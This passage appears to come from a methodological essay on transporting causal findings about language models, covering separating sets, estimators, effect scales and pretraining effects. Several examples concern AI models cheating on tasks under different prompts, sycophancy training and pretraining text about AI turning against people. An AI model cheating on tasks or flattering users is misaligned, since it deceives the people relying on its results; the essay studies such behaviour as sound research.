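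Fine-tuning a finished model works the same way. Mytsyk and colleagues' method starts from a post-trained model, so the separating set contains that model's weights before the extra training. It must not contain the weights after that training, because the treatment has changed them, as the drug changed cholesterol. The fine-tuning must also start with a fresh optimizer state. If it reuses the state saved from earlier training, some of the model's history can affect the result without passing through the weights.

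The result is different for a treatment during training, such as adding maths data to pretraining, because the final weights then lie between the treatment and the outcome. Among models with identical architectures and final weights, those that saw the extra maths data behave exactly like those that did not, so holding the final weights fixed would hide the effect. The formula from the cholesterol example does not help much either. To use it, researchers would need to know which weights the treatment produces in the target. They would have to train the target with the treatment to find out, and they could then test the trained model directly.

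For a treatment during training, researchers instead need to know the rest of the target's recipe, including what happens after the treatment, because post-training might erase or strengthen the effect of the maths data. More generally, the architecture and the weights at the moment a treatment begins screen off earlier training, but not later training. Researchers who add a data source halfway through pretraining can use a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from that moment, in place of the history of the first half. They still need to know the recipe for the second half and for post-training.

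Anyone with the weights of an open model can therefore study a new prompt or fine-tuning method on it, even if the developer keeps its training data and methods secret. But finding out what different pretraining data would have done requires the training recipe, which the published weights do not contain.

Researchers often avoid this problem by fine-tuning a finished model instead of changing its pretraining. König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment and show how it can mislead. For example, many researchers measure how much a model reveals of private text in its training data by fine-tuning it on such text for several passes. In pretraining, a model is typically trained on a text only once, and if that happens early, it usually soon forgets the text. Fine-tuning therefore tends to overestimate the leak. The substitution makes transport easier, because the weights now screen off the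 history, but it measures the effect of a different treatment. It is valid only if the proxy treatment a′ has the same effect as the original one, τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ), which König and colleagues class as a question of construct validity.

### Replacing weights with summaries

Even for a finished model, the separating set is almost impossible to use. The transport formula requires the treatment's effect at the target's own weights, which a study can measure only if it includes the target or an exact copy. Two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, so overlap fails.

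Statisticians face a milder form of this problem when they compare treated and untreated people outside an experiment. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more characteristics usually makes it more plausible that the two groups are comparable, but it also makes it less plausible that every kind of person occurs in both.

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) examines strict overlap, which requires every kind of person to have at least some fixed minimum chance of being in either group. This limits how much the groups can differ overall, and the limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows. The limit can be severe even with one characteristic. If that characteristic follows a bell curve in both groups, strict overlap holds only when the curves are identical, because otherwise the ratio of one group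 to the other grows without bound in the tails. The same reasoning applies to a study population and a target population. With language models, the characteristics are billions of weights, and each population may contain only a few models.

Researchers therefore have to replace the weights with a summary, such as a capability score, a refusal rate or the starting rate of the behaviour in question. A summary z is good enough if the remaining differences between models with the same z do not matter for the outcome under treatment:

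P(y | do(x), z, m) = P(y | do(x), z)

Here the deployment setup and prompts are the same throughout. A model's scores and rates are effects of its weights, just as language skill is an effect of age, so they may only be proxies for whatever modifies the treatment's effect. For example, the starting rate of cheating was not a good enough summary of whatever modified the effect of Kouremetis and colleagues' severe prompt.

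Size has a different weakness because it is a cause of the weights. Comparing only models of the same size blocks the path from the selection node on size, but leaves open the paths from data and post-training. Comparing models within one family holds more of the training recipe fixed, though usually not all of it.

Using several summaries together might capture more of what matters, but it soon brings back the overlap problem. Five summaries with three levels each define 243 kinds of model, while Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models, an unusually large sample. Researchers can hope that only a few characteristics modify any given effect, but they have to find out which ones by experiment, and a summary that works for one treatment may fail for another.

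### Models and prompts as units

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. Lin writes that language models have an "ambiguous inferential status", meaning that a model is neither one person answering repeatedly nor a population of separate people.

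The right unit depends on the claim. For a claim about one model's behaviour across many prompts, the units are the prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts each test prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one measurement, this reduced 670 rows of data to 52 units. In another, counting every row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a related error, in which researchers compare prompts using a single answer to each and mistake a difference that may be due to chance for an effect of the wording.

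If the claim is about models in general, the models are units too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes this as a choice between fixed and random factors. Researchers can treat models as fixed if they care only about the ones they tested, and differences between those models are then part of the result. If they want to draw conclusions about capable language models generally, they should treat their models as a random sample, and the differences then add to the uncertainty.

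A standard calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers test M models on the same Q prompts, with K runs per model and prompt in each condition. If σ² stands for the variance of the effect from each source, the squared standard error of the average effect is

σ²(models) / M + σ²(prompts) / Q + σ²(model–prompt combinations) / (MQ) + σ²(runs) / (MQK)

More prompts and more runs shrink every term except the first. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between models, five models leave a standard error of at least 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, even with a million prompts. (The measured effects in Mytsyk and colleagues' five models have a standard deviation of 8 to 10 points, some of it noise.)

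The uncertainty is even larger for a single new model, because its effect will differ from the average. The standard error of the prediction is at least √(100 + 20), or about 11 points. Testing a thousand models would lower it only to 10. The remaining 10 points reflect how much individual recipes differ from the average, a difference that Assumption 5 requires to be zero. Only information about what modifies the effect can reduce this uncertainty further. The calculation is also optimistic, because it treats the tested models as a random sample, whereas most researchers choose theirs by hand.

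Repeated runs of one model cannot replace runs of different models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes this point about a statistic that psychologists use to measure how much results vary between groups or sites. When researchers compute it from repeated runs of one model, it reflects the randomness of that model's answers, not real differences within a population.

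König and colleagues' studies of a single training run have the same limitation. They may use millions of documents as units, but all the documents belong to one model. The average across those documents may not hold even for a particular document in that run, which is the subject of Assumption 6.

Differences in prompts can also cause a transport problem. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. The weights stayed the same, so the selection node on prompts would be enough to account for the reversals. Lin concludes that researchers must often limit a causal claim to the exact wording they used, unless they have tested other wordings.

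### The honesty vector

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects transportability theory to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. One of its examples is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations to shift its behaviour. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Joshi and colleagues imagine that somebody has found a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on a certain set of prompts, and ask whether it would also work on other types of prompt, on other models and in conditions that did not occur during development.

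They do not work the example through, but each question corresponds to part of the diagram. If the question is whether the finding holds for other prompts, the finished model stays the same and only the selection node on prompts matters. Researchers would then look for features of the prompts that modify the vector's effect. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) shows that such effects can be specific to a task. The study looked for directions in a model's activations that influence whether it answers from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. On questions about colours, directions derived from colour questions closed 0.736 of the target gap, compared with only 0.214 for directions derived from questions about materials.

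The first difficulty in transporting the finding to other models is the treatment itself. GPT-4's vector has one number for each activation in a particular layer. Another model may have a different number of activations in that layer, and even if the number is the same, an activation in the same position may not play the same role. Researchers would therefore have to derive a new vector by the same procedure. The treatment they transport is then the procedure of deriving and adding a vector, which may produce a better vector in one model than in another.

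*Recurrence Is Not Enough* reports an experiment on two Gemma models. In each model, the researchers used the same procedure to find 22 internal features that recurred in all four language settings and seemed to be involved in translation. When they strengthened or removed these features, only one of the 22 in each model had the expected effect. Finding a similar-looking feature in a second model therefore does not establish that changing it will have a similar effect.

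When the deployment conditions change, the weights stay the same and the selection node points to the deployment setup. For example, if researchers tested the vector without tools and the deployed model can search the web, they need to know whether tool access modifies the vector's effect.

Joshi and colleagues list what interpretability researchers can intervene on: inputs, activations, features learned from activations, and weights. All of these interventions act on a finished model, so the model screens off its training history from their results. However, many of the treatments that interest König and colleagues take place during training.

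The same paper argues that failures of model editing, in which researchers change weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour, are "predictable consequences of unexamined transportability assumptions". Some edits stop working when a user paraphrases the question. But Joshi and colleagues leave for future research whether the theory could have predicted such failures before anyone made the edit.

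They also ran a pilot study of how interpretability papers describe their results, using Pearl's three levels of causal claim. A first-level claim would be that certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. A second-level claim would be that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. A third-level claim would be that the model would have refused a particular request it answered if an activation had been different. For 186 claims from 50 papers, the pilot compared the level the method supported with the level the wording suggested. Of the 185 that could be scored, 53.5% had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supported.

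The estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight, and when seven language models classified the claims again, their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as claims that a mechanism is unique. The pilot gives no figure for how often papers extend a result to models they did not test. A paper could describe an intervention on one model accurately and still give no reason to expect the same effect in another.

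*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) restricts its causal claims to "interventions within a fixed trained model". These claims need no selection nodes for training data, size or post-training, because they concern only the model the researchers tested.

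## Computing the effect in the target

Suppose researchers test whether a system prompt reduces cheating in eight models. Six are instruction-tuned, meaning developers post-trained them only on example answers, and the prompt lowers the cheating rate of each by 20 percentage points. The other two also went through reinforcement learning (RL), and the prompt lowers their rates by only 8 points each. The plain average effect is (6 × −20 + 2 × −8) / 8 = −17 points.

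A company wants to use the prompt on its own 24 models, of which 6 are instruction-tuned and 18 are RL-trained. If the prompt has the same effect on models of the same kind in both groups, the transport formula gives

0.25 × −20 + 0.75 × −8 = −11 points

The plain average would have overstated the benefit by more than half. This invented example takes one line of arithmetic because a single yes-or-no characteristic explains all the variation. Real cases usually need a statistical estimator, and every estimator described below depends on two assumptions.

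### Comparable effects and overlap

One assumption is that a unit's effect does not depend on whether it belongs to the study or the target, once the relevant characteristics Z are held fixed:

Y(1) − Y(0) ⊥ S | Z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and S records which population the unit belongs to. Egami and Hartman (2019), in *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results*, call any Z that meets this condition a separating set. The term is stricter in selection diagrams, where Z must make the outcomes themselves independent of S, not only the difference between them. Suppose the company's instruction-tuned models cheat on 60% of tasks without the prompt, while the tested ones cheat on 40%. If the prompt lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, the assumption about effects still holds even though the outcomes differ.

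The study alone cannot show whether the assumption is true, because nobody has tried the prompt on the company's models. If those models went through much more RL than the two tested models, and the amount of RL also modifies the effect, −8 is the wrong figure for them.

The other assumption, overlap, is that every relevant kind of unit in the target also occurs in the study. The study can include kinds that the target lacks, since they get no weight. If the company adds a model post-trained in a third way, say with preference training alone, the study has no estimate for it. Neither −17 nor −11 is a reasonable substitute, because both are averages over other kinds of model.

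### Weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimators

A weighting estimator counts each tested unit as many times as it takes to make the study resemble the target. The six tested instruction-tuned models stand for six at the company, so each gets a weight of 1. The two tested RL-trained models stand for 18, so each gets a weight of 9:

(6 × 1 × −20 + 2 × 9 × −8) / 24 = −11 points

When there are many characteristics, or continuous ones, researchers cannot simply count the units of each kind. Instead they pool the two groups and fit a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts from a unit's characteristics which group it belongs to. The weight is the odds that such a unit comes from the target:

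w(z) = P(target | z) / P(study | z)

Of the 20 RL-trained models in the pooled data, 18 belong to the company and 2 to the study, which again gives 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. *Transporting*, a guide to these methods, calls this inverse odds weighting and recommends it when the study and target populations are completely separate. If each model has run both with and without the prompt, researchers can weight its effect directly, whereas in a medical trial they have to weight the treated and untreated groups separately and then subtract.

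Weighting can let a few units dominate the result. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the eight weighted models give about as much precision as 3.4 equally weighted ones. If the measured effect in one of the RL-trained models had been −2 instead of −8, the plain average would have moved by less than a point, but the weighted estimate would have moved from −11 to −8.75.

With an outcome-model estimator, researchers use the study to estimate how the outcome depends on a unit's characteristics, with and without the treatment. They then predict both outcomes for every unit in the target and average the differences. In the example, they would predict a change of −20 for 6 of the company's models and −8 for 18, which again averages to −11. The two estimators can disagree if the characteristic is continuous, such as the amount of RL training. Researchers then have to choose a shape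 for the relationship, such as a straight line, and a poor choice makes the predictions less accurate.

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and corrects them by the weighted average of the errors that the model makes in the study. Suppose the researchers wrongly assume that the prompt works equally well on every model, and predict −17 for each. In the study, this prediction is off by −3 points for the instruction-tuned models and by +9 for the RL-trained ones. The weighted average error is

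(6 × 1 × −3 + 2 × 9 × 9) / 24 = +6 points

and −17 + 6 = −11. The weights have repaired a bad outcome model. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, every error is zero, so the weights do no harm. The estimate is therefore right, apart from chance, as long as one of the two models is right, and the researchers need not know which. But if an unmeasured characteristic modifies the effect and differs between the populations, neither model includes it and the estimator offers no protection.

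Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, recommend doubly robust estimators in most cases. They prefer outcome models when effects vary little or the weights vary a lot, and weighted regression when researchers know much more about the study's units than about the target's. They tried all three approaches on a Miami experiment where a ten-minute doorstep conversation had reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Their target was all adults in Florida, and they adjusted for age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party. The estimates for Florida were close to the original result but generally less certain, because adjusting for differences between the two populations added uncertainty.

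### Adjusting for selection or for effect variation

A difference between two populations distorts the average effect only if it is related both to which units entered the study and to how large their effects are. Egami and Hartman (2019) call the variables that explain which units entered the study the sampling set, and those that explain why effects vary the heterogeneity set. Adjusting for every variable in either set is enough to remove the distortion.

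Suppose the researchers in the example had a small budget and chose models only by price. They tested seven cheap models, one of them RL-trained, and one expensive model, also RL-trained. The company has seven cheap models, one of them RL-trained, and 17 expensive ones, all RL-trained. Price explains selection, and post-training explains the size of the effect. The average effect in the study was about −18.3 points among cheap models and −8 in the expensive one, so adjusting for price gives

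(7 × −18.3 + 17 × −8) / 24 = −11 points

This calculation gives the same answer as before without using post-training. Only price affected selection, so the tested models at each price have the same mix of post-training as the company's models at that price, and therefore the same average effect. Adjusting for post-training works because models with the same post-training respond equally, so it does not matter how the researchers chose among them.

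The price adjustment is less precise here because one expensive model has to represent 17. The adjustment would be impossible if the researchers had tested no expensive models. The same problem is common in AI research, where many experimenters test only models with open weights. They know exactly what determined their selection, but they cannot adjust for it because their studies include no closed models. They can still use the heterogeneity set, which requires overlap only in the characteristics that modify the effect. The estimate for a closed RL-trained model would then be −8, provided that nothing else about closed models changes the effect.

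Researchers can also mix the two sets. In one of Egami and Hartman's diagrams, three variables explain selection and three explain effect variation, with one variable in both groups. The smallest set that works contains only the shared variable and one other. This helps when researchers have detailed records of the study's units but know little about the target.

Egami and Hartman developed a way to search for such sets and applied it to a Ugandan programme that gave groups of young adults grants to pay for training and start a trade. The government chose at random which of 535 groups received grants. The experimenters recorded about 40 characteristics of the participants, but a survey of the target population in Northern Uganda covered only eight of them. The original analysis adjusted for all eight. With added assumptions about what modifies the effect, Egami and Hartman needed to adjust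 for only about four on average. Their estimates were similar to the original ones, and the standard errors were smaller for 14 of the 17 outcomes.

They then considered that social connections and an affinity for business might also have helped people get into the programme. The survey measured neither, so the usual adjustment for selection was impossible. For 12 of the 17 outcomes, the method still found a usable set of surveyed variables in more than 95% of resampled datasets. It searches the experimental data for variables that make the outcome independent of everything that drove selection, so it works only if the experimenters measured those drivers in their own participants.

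### A simulated code-review experiment

In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (April 2026), Frattini, Torkar and colleagues proposed using these methods in software engineering, where to their knowledge nobody had used them. In their example, the units are programmers, the treatment is using generative AI to review code, and the outcome is how well a programmer finds defects. Experienced programmers probably gain less from the AI's suggestions and are harder to recruit. An experiment made up mostly of students would therefore overestimate the benefit for the profession.

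Frattini and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 programmers with a true average effect of 16.7. About 175 entered the experiment, and inexperienced programmers were more likely to take part. Over 50 simulations, the plain difference between the treated and untreated groups greatly overestimated the effect. A regression that let the effect vary with experience overestimated it less. The weighting estimates centred near the true value but varied widely between simulations, while the outcome-model estimates were accurate and stable.

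A likely reason for the outcome-model estimator's success is that it averages its predictions over the target population's experience levels, which the regression does not use. Frattini and colleagues instead attribute the regression's error to its assumption that the effect changes linearly with experience, which was false in their simulation. Their explanation seems less likely because the outcome-model estimator, as they describe it, also fits straight lines.

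The simulation demonstrates the method but doesn't test it on real data. It assumes that experience is the only effect modifier and that researchers measure it perfectly. In practice, years of work are a crude measure of experience, and other modifiers may be unknown. Frattini and colleagues therefore want the field to identify its main effect modifiers, agree on how to measure them and survey their distribution among working programmers. They also apply the idea to the software and tasks in experiments, since researchers often use small or open-source systems and simplified tasks.

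They advise researchers who already have a sample of students to recruit a few senior engineers instead of many more students. The same reasoning applies to the eight models. If the true effects vary around −20 and −8 with a standard deviation of 5 points within each kind, the standard error of the company's estimate is about 2.7 points. Testing 100 more instruction-tuned models would barely change it, but testing two more RL-trained ones would reduce it to 1.9.

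### The choice of scale

So far, the effect has been a difference in percentage points. Suppose a treatment lowers the rate of some behaviour from 40% to 20% in the study, and the target starts at 10%. Subtracting 20 points from 10% gives an impossible rate of −10%. Researchers could instead assume that the treatment halves the rate, or that it multiplies the odds by a constant factor. The odds are the rate divided by its complement, so they fall from 40/60 to 20/80 in the study, a factor of 0.375. Researchers could also assume that the treatment multiplies the rate at which the behaviour does not occur by a constant factor, here 80/60. The table shows the rate that each assumption predicts under treatment.

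| Assumed constant | Value in the study | Target starts at 10% | Target starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −20 points | −10% (impossible) | 50% |
| Ratio of rates | 0.5 | 5% | 35% |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 4% | 47% |
| Ratio of rates of not showing the behaviour | 1.33 | −20% (impossible) | 60% |

When starting rates differ, a characteristic can modify an effect on one scale but not on another. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* with drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 both in people at mild risk and in people at moderate risk. But the risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the mild-risk group and by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group. Doctors would have to treat 167 people at mild risk to prevent one stroke, but only 13 at moderate risk.

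The same may be true of the eight models. If the instruction-tuned models cheat on 40% of tasks without the prompt and the RL-trained ones on 16%, then drops of 20 and 8 points mean the prompt halves the rate in both. Post-training would then modify the effect measured in percentage points but not the effect measured as a ratio. If the company's models have the same starting rates, they cheat on 22% of tasks on average, and halving that rate again gives an 11-point drop. The ratio can also be applied to the model trained a third way. If it starts at 10%, the prompt should bring it to 5%, but this is an extrapolation, because nobody has shown that the prompt halves cheating in models of that kind.

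The easiest measure to transport depends on how the treatment works. Colnet and colleagues show that transporting the difference generally requires adjusting for the fewest variables. The average difference in a population is the average of the differences in its subgroups, so there is no need to adjust for characteristics that affect only the starting rate. In one of their simulations, four characteristics differed between the populations and affected the outcome, but only two of them modified the difference. Adjusting for those two was enough to transport the difference, while transporting the other measures required adjusting for all four.

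The ratio of rates is also an average over subgroups, but the weights depend on each subgroup's starting rate. The odds ratio cannot always be written as such an average. In an invented trial that Colnet and colleagues describe, the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and among men but 0.26 in the two groups combined. Researchers can transport any of these measures by predicting the rates with and without treatment separately and then comparing them. This requires adjusting for every characteristic that affects the outcome and differs between the populations.

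The difference can lose its advantage when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt's example of a trial of Russian roulette. The game kills one player in six, but only people who would otherwise have survived the trial can die because of it. It raises the death rate by about 17 percentage points in a population where no one would otherwise die, but by only about 8 where half would die anyway. The difference therefore depends on the starting death rate, while the ratio of survival rates is 5/6 in every population.

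The physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps worked out the general rule in 1958, and *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2016) later gave it a formal causal model. A treatment that only ever prevents an outcome can act only on units that would otherwise have had it. If it prevents the outcome in the same share of those units in every population, the ratio of outcome rates with and without treatment is constant across populations. If a treatment only ever causes the outcome, and does so in the same share of the units that would otherwise not have had it, the ratio of the rates of not having the outcome is constant instead.

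In one of their examples, a drug raises the rate of a side effect from 2% to 3%, and the rate in the target is 10% without the drug. The ordinary ratio predicts 15% with the drug, but the reversed ratio predicts 10.9%. If the drug never prevents the side effect, 15% implies that, among people who would not otherwise have had it, the drug causes it in a much larger share in the target than in the study, merely because the side effect is already more common in the target.

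Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that Sheps's approach also matches how people carry causal knowledge from one setting to another. Medical guidance is simpler. Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines tell clinicians to multiply a patient's starting risk by the relative risk.

The rule can fail badly when a treatment prevents some cases and causes others. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson describe a treatment that prevents 95% of the cases that would otherwise occur but causes the outcome in 1% of the people who would otherwise have avoided it. Although the treatment acts the same way in every population, it roughly doubles the risk where the starting risk is 0.5% and cuts it by about three quarters where the starting risk is 5%.

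The same treatment could plausibly reduce a behavior in some AI models and increase it in others. A prompt that lists forbidden shortcuts may deter a model that would have used them and suggest them to one that would not. Measuring the effect on a different scale, such as a ratio, also does not guarantee that it will be constant across models. In Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of the cheating rate under the severe prompt to the rate under the neutral prompt was 0 in Claude Opus 4.8 but 1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is safest to report each model's rates with and without the treatment, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they can defend.

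### Populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts

The estimators above adjust for differences between the units in the study and those in the target. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman distinguish four ways a study can differ from its target: population, treatment, outcome and context. Researchers often leave such differences unexamined. Only 11% of the experimental studies published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 contained a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

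In the cheating example, the population is the models. The treatment differs if the company rewrites the prompt, and the outcome differs if the study measured cheating on puzzles but the company cares about cheating on customers' code. Egami and Hartman offer no general statistical adjustment for these two dimensions. Researchers have to assume that the new version of the treatment or outcome gives the same average effect. They can best make this assumption plausible by testing the real treatment and measuring the real outcome from the start.

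Context covers conditions that are the same throughout the study but different in the target. Whether a characteristic belongs to the population or the context therefore depends on the study. If only some of the eight models had web access, it would be a characteristic of the population, and researchers could adjust for it. If none had web access, it would be part of the context.

To transport an effect to a new context, researchers need to know why the context matters. Egami and Hartman call the variables through which it acts context moderators, M. Their contextual exclusion restriction says that the context has no other influence on the outcome:

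Y(t, M = m, c) = Y(t, M = m, c*)

Here *t* is the treatment, *c* the study's context and *c\** the target's. In the Miami experiment, the number of transgender people in a voter's neighbourhood may moderate the effect. If the effect differed between Miami in 2015 and New York in 2020 only because of this number, the treatment would have the same effect in both places on voters with the same number of transgender neighbours. Researchers could then adjust for this number, because it varies within Miami.

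Randomization cannot make the restriction true, so researchers have to defend it using what they know about the two contexts. The treatment must also not affect the moderators. For an AI agent, the number of steps a task requires might be a suitable moderator, but the number of steps the agent takes would not be, because a treatment such as a prompt against cheating could change it.

### Generalizing only the sign

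When researchers cannot transport the size of an effect, they may still be able to transport its direction. Egami and Hartman suggest deliberately varying the units, treatments, outcomes or contexts within a study and checking whether the effect keeps the same sign. A consistent sign supports a conclusion about the target under their range assumption, which is that the target's effect lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. There is no estimate for the model trained a third way, but if its effect lies between −20 and −8 points, the prompt reduces its cheating.

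Researchers could require a statistically significant effect in every variation, but one noisy result would then make the test inconclusive. Egami and Hartman instead ask for how many of the K variations there is evidence of an effect in the expected direction. They put the one-sided p-values in order, from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍K₎, and adjust them:

p̃₍₁₎ = K × p₍₁₎

p̃₍r₎ = the larger of (K − r + 1) × p₍r₎ and p̃₍r−1₎

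The adjusted value p̃₍r₎ tests whether at least *r* of the effects have the expected sign. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 become 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08 for *r* = 1, 2 and 3. At the usual 5% threshold, there is enough evidence that the effect has the expected sign in at least one of the three variations, but not enough evidence that it does in at least two. The test remains valid when the results are correlated, as they may be for models from the same family.

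Egami and Hartman applied the test to four survey experiments on how people in the United States and Denmark assign credit for good economic news. The theory was that supporters of the governing party would give the government more credit after good news than after bad news, while opposition supporters would give it less. Among opposition supporters, 11 of 12 estimates passed the test, compared with only 8 of 12 among government supporters, where most of the failures came from Denmark.

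Six of the 12 estimates came from a task that only the American study used, so the results don't establish that the theory works less well in Denmark. Slough and Tyson (2025) show in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* that agreement or disagreement in sign is informative about external validity only if the studies compare the same conditions and measure the outcome in the same way. Adding more studies reduces random error, but it can magnify the distortion from differences in design.

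This is a serious limitation for published experiments on AI models, which often use different control prompts and definitions of cheating. In the sycophancy study, Mytsyk and colleagues used the same training method and test on all five models, so differences in design are less likely to explain the mix of increases and decreases. Even if the small increases in three of the models are noise, those results give little reason to expect the training to reduce sycophancy in a sixth model.

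## Training data and initial weights

Researchers can adjust an estimate only for effect modifiers they have identified. The earliest candidates in a language model's development are its initial weights and its pretraining data. Researchers who cannot test a treatment on the target model need to know how these factors can change the treatment's effect.

### Practice before the test

A treatment may have little effect on a model whose training already included something similar. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found this with fine-tuning on test-like questions. They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters and were trained between 2021 and mid-2024. Among models pretrained with the same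 amount of computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 maths problems, and the newer models' lead disappeared. In the paper's regression estimates, fine-tuning raised the older models' scores by about 7 points more than the newer models' on MMLU and about 17 points more on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that developers had begun to include material resembling the tests in pretraining, a practice the researchers call training on the test task. Some developers' reports from that period mention adding instruction data or reworking documents into questions and answers.

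Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that earlier practice was responsible. The researchers therefore fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outperformed the older ones. This lead vanished when both groups received further practice, so the same practice had helped the originals more than the copies. The two groups differed only in whether they had received earlier practice.

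The copies were trained on the task during fine-tuning, whereas the newer models were presumably trained on it during pretraining. The two kinds of training seem to have similar effects. A classifier given only a model's computing budget and GSM8K score could tell older models from newer ones with 74% accuracy. After the older models were trained on the task, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

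Leaked test questions could also explain the newer models' lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this with two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they had a large lead on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

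Practice also changed the apparent effect of model size. Without practice, even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, did no better than chance on MMLU, so a study of Pythia alone would have found no benefit from a bigger model. Across the older models, scores began to rise above chance at about the amount of compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the amount used to train Pythia 410M.

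In transportability terms, the researchers did not have to measure an effect modifier because they set it to the same value in every model. In their causal graph, a model's date affects its computing budget and its amount of practice, and all three affect its score. Fine-tuning every model until more practice no longer helps fixes the amount of practice, which deletes the arrows into it. Differences in pretraining data can then no longer affect the score through practice, although they may still affect it in other ways.

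This works only if the fine-tuning exhausts the benefit of practice. On two harder tests, the same practice material reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% (MMLU Pro) and 33% (the hardest problems in MATH), perhaps because it resembled those tests less closely. The method also requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power, about 10,000 hours on H100 chips for the 56 models. König and colleagues point out that the experiment measures how well a model adapts to a test rather than how pretraining affected its ability.

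Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They tested whether the best model on one benchmark is also the best on others. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 76% of pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after.

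Giving the models equal practice made their rankings carry over better from one test to another. This is indirect evidence that unequal practice had caused the rankings to disagree, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary how much practice each model had in pretraining. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters.

### The data mix and the best choice of data

Developers often use small models to decide how large to make the next model and what to train it on. This is risky because, in the studies König and colleagues cite, scaling laws depended on the data mix, and conclusions about data depended on other training settings.

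If a scaling law depends on the data mix, then the mix modifies the effect of size. Suppose that a model with one billion parameters has a prediction error of 3.00 after training on mix A and 3.10 after training on mix B. Each doubling in size lowers the error by 0.10 with mix A and by 0.13 with mix B. At 64 billion parameters, six doublings later, the error is 2.40 with mix A and 2.32 with mix B. A developer who had compared the mixes only in the small model would have chosen the wrong one. (The figures are invented, and real scaling laws are curves rather than straight lines.)

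If the data mix modifies the effect of size, then size also modifies the effect of the data mix, because both statements describe the same four errors. Developers therefore cannot use a scaling law fitted on one mix to tell which mix is better for a large model. They would need a separate law for each mix, or a reason to believe that the difference in error between the mixes is the same at every size.

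Which of two datasets produces the better model may also depend on a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers who compare the datasets at only one learning rate do not know whether their conclusion applies to a developer who uses a different one. They could repeat the comparison at several learning rates, which takes more compute but shows whether the same dataset is better each time.

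Pooling published models from different families gives a more precise average effect, but König and colleagues note that estimating how the effect varies with the recipe takes more data from each family.

### Text about AI in pretraining

The pretraining data of language models includes a great deal of text about AI, including stories and arguments about AI systems that turn against people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves by training four models on different data. One was trained on ordinary, unfiltered data and another on filtered data. For the other two, documents about AI were "upsampled", meaning they made up a larger share of the data. One of these models received extra text about AI that behaves well, and the other received extra text about AI that behaves badly. All four models then went through identical post-training.

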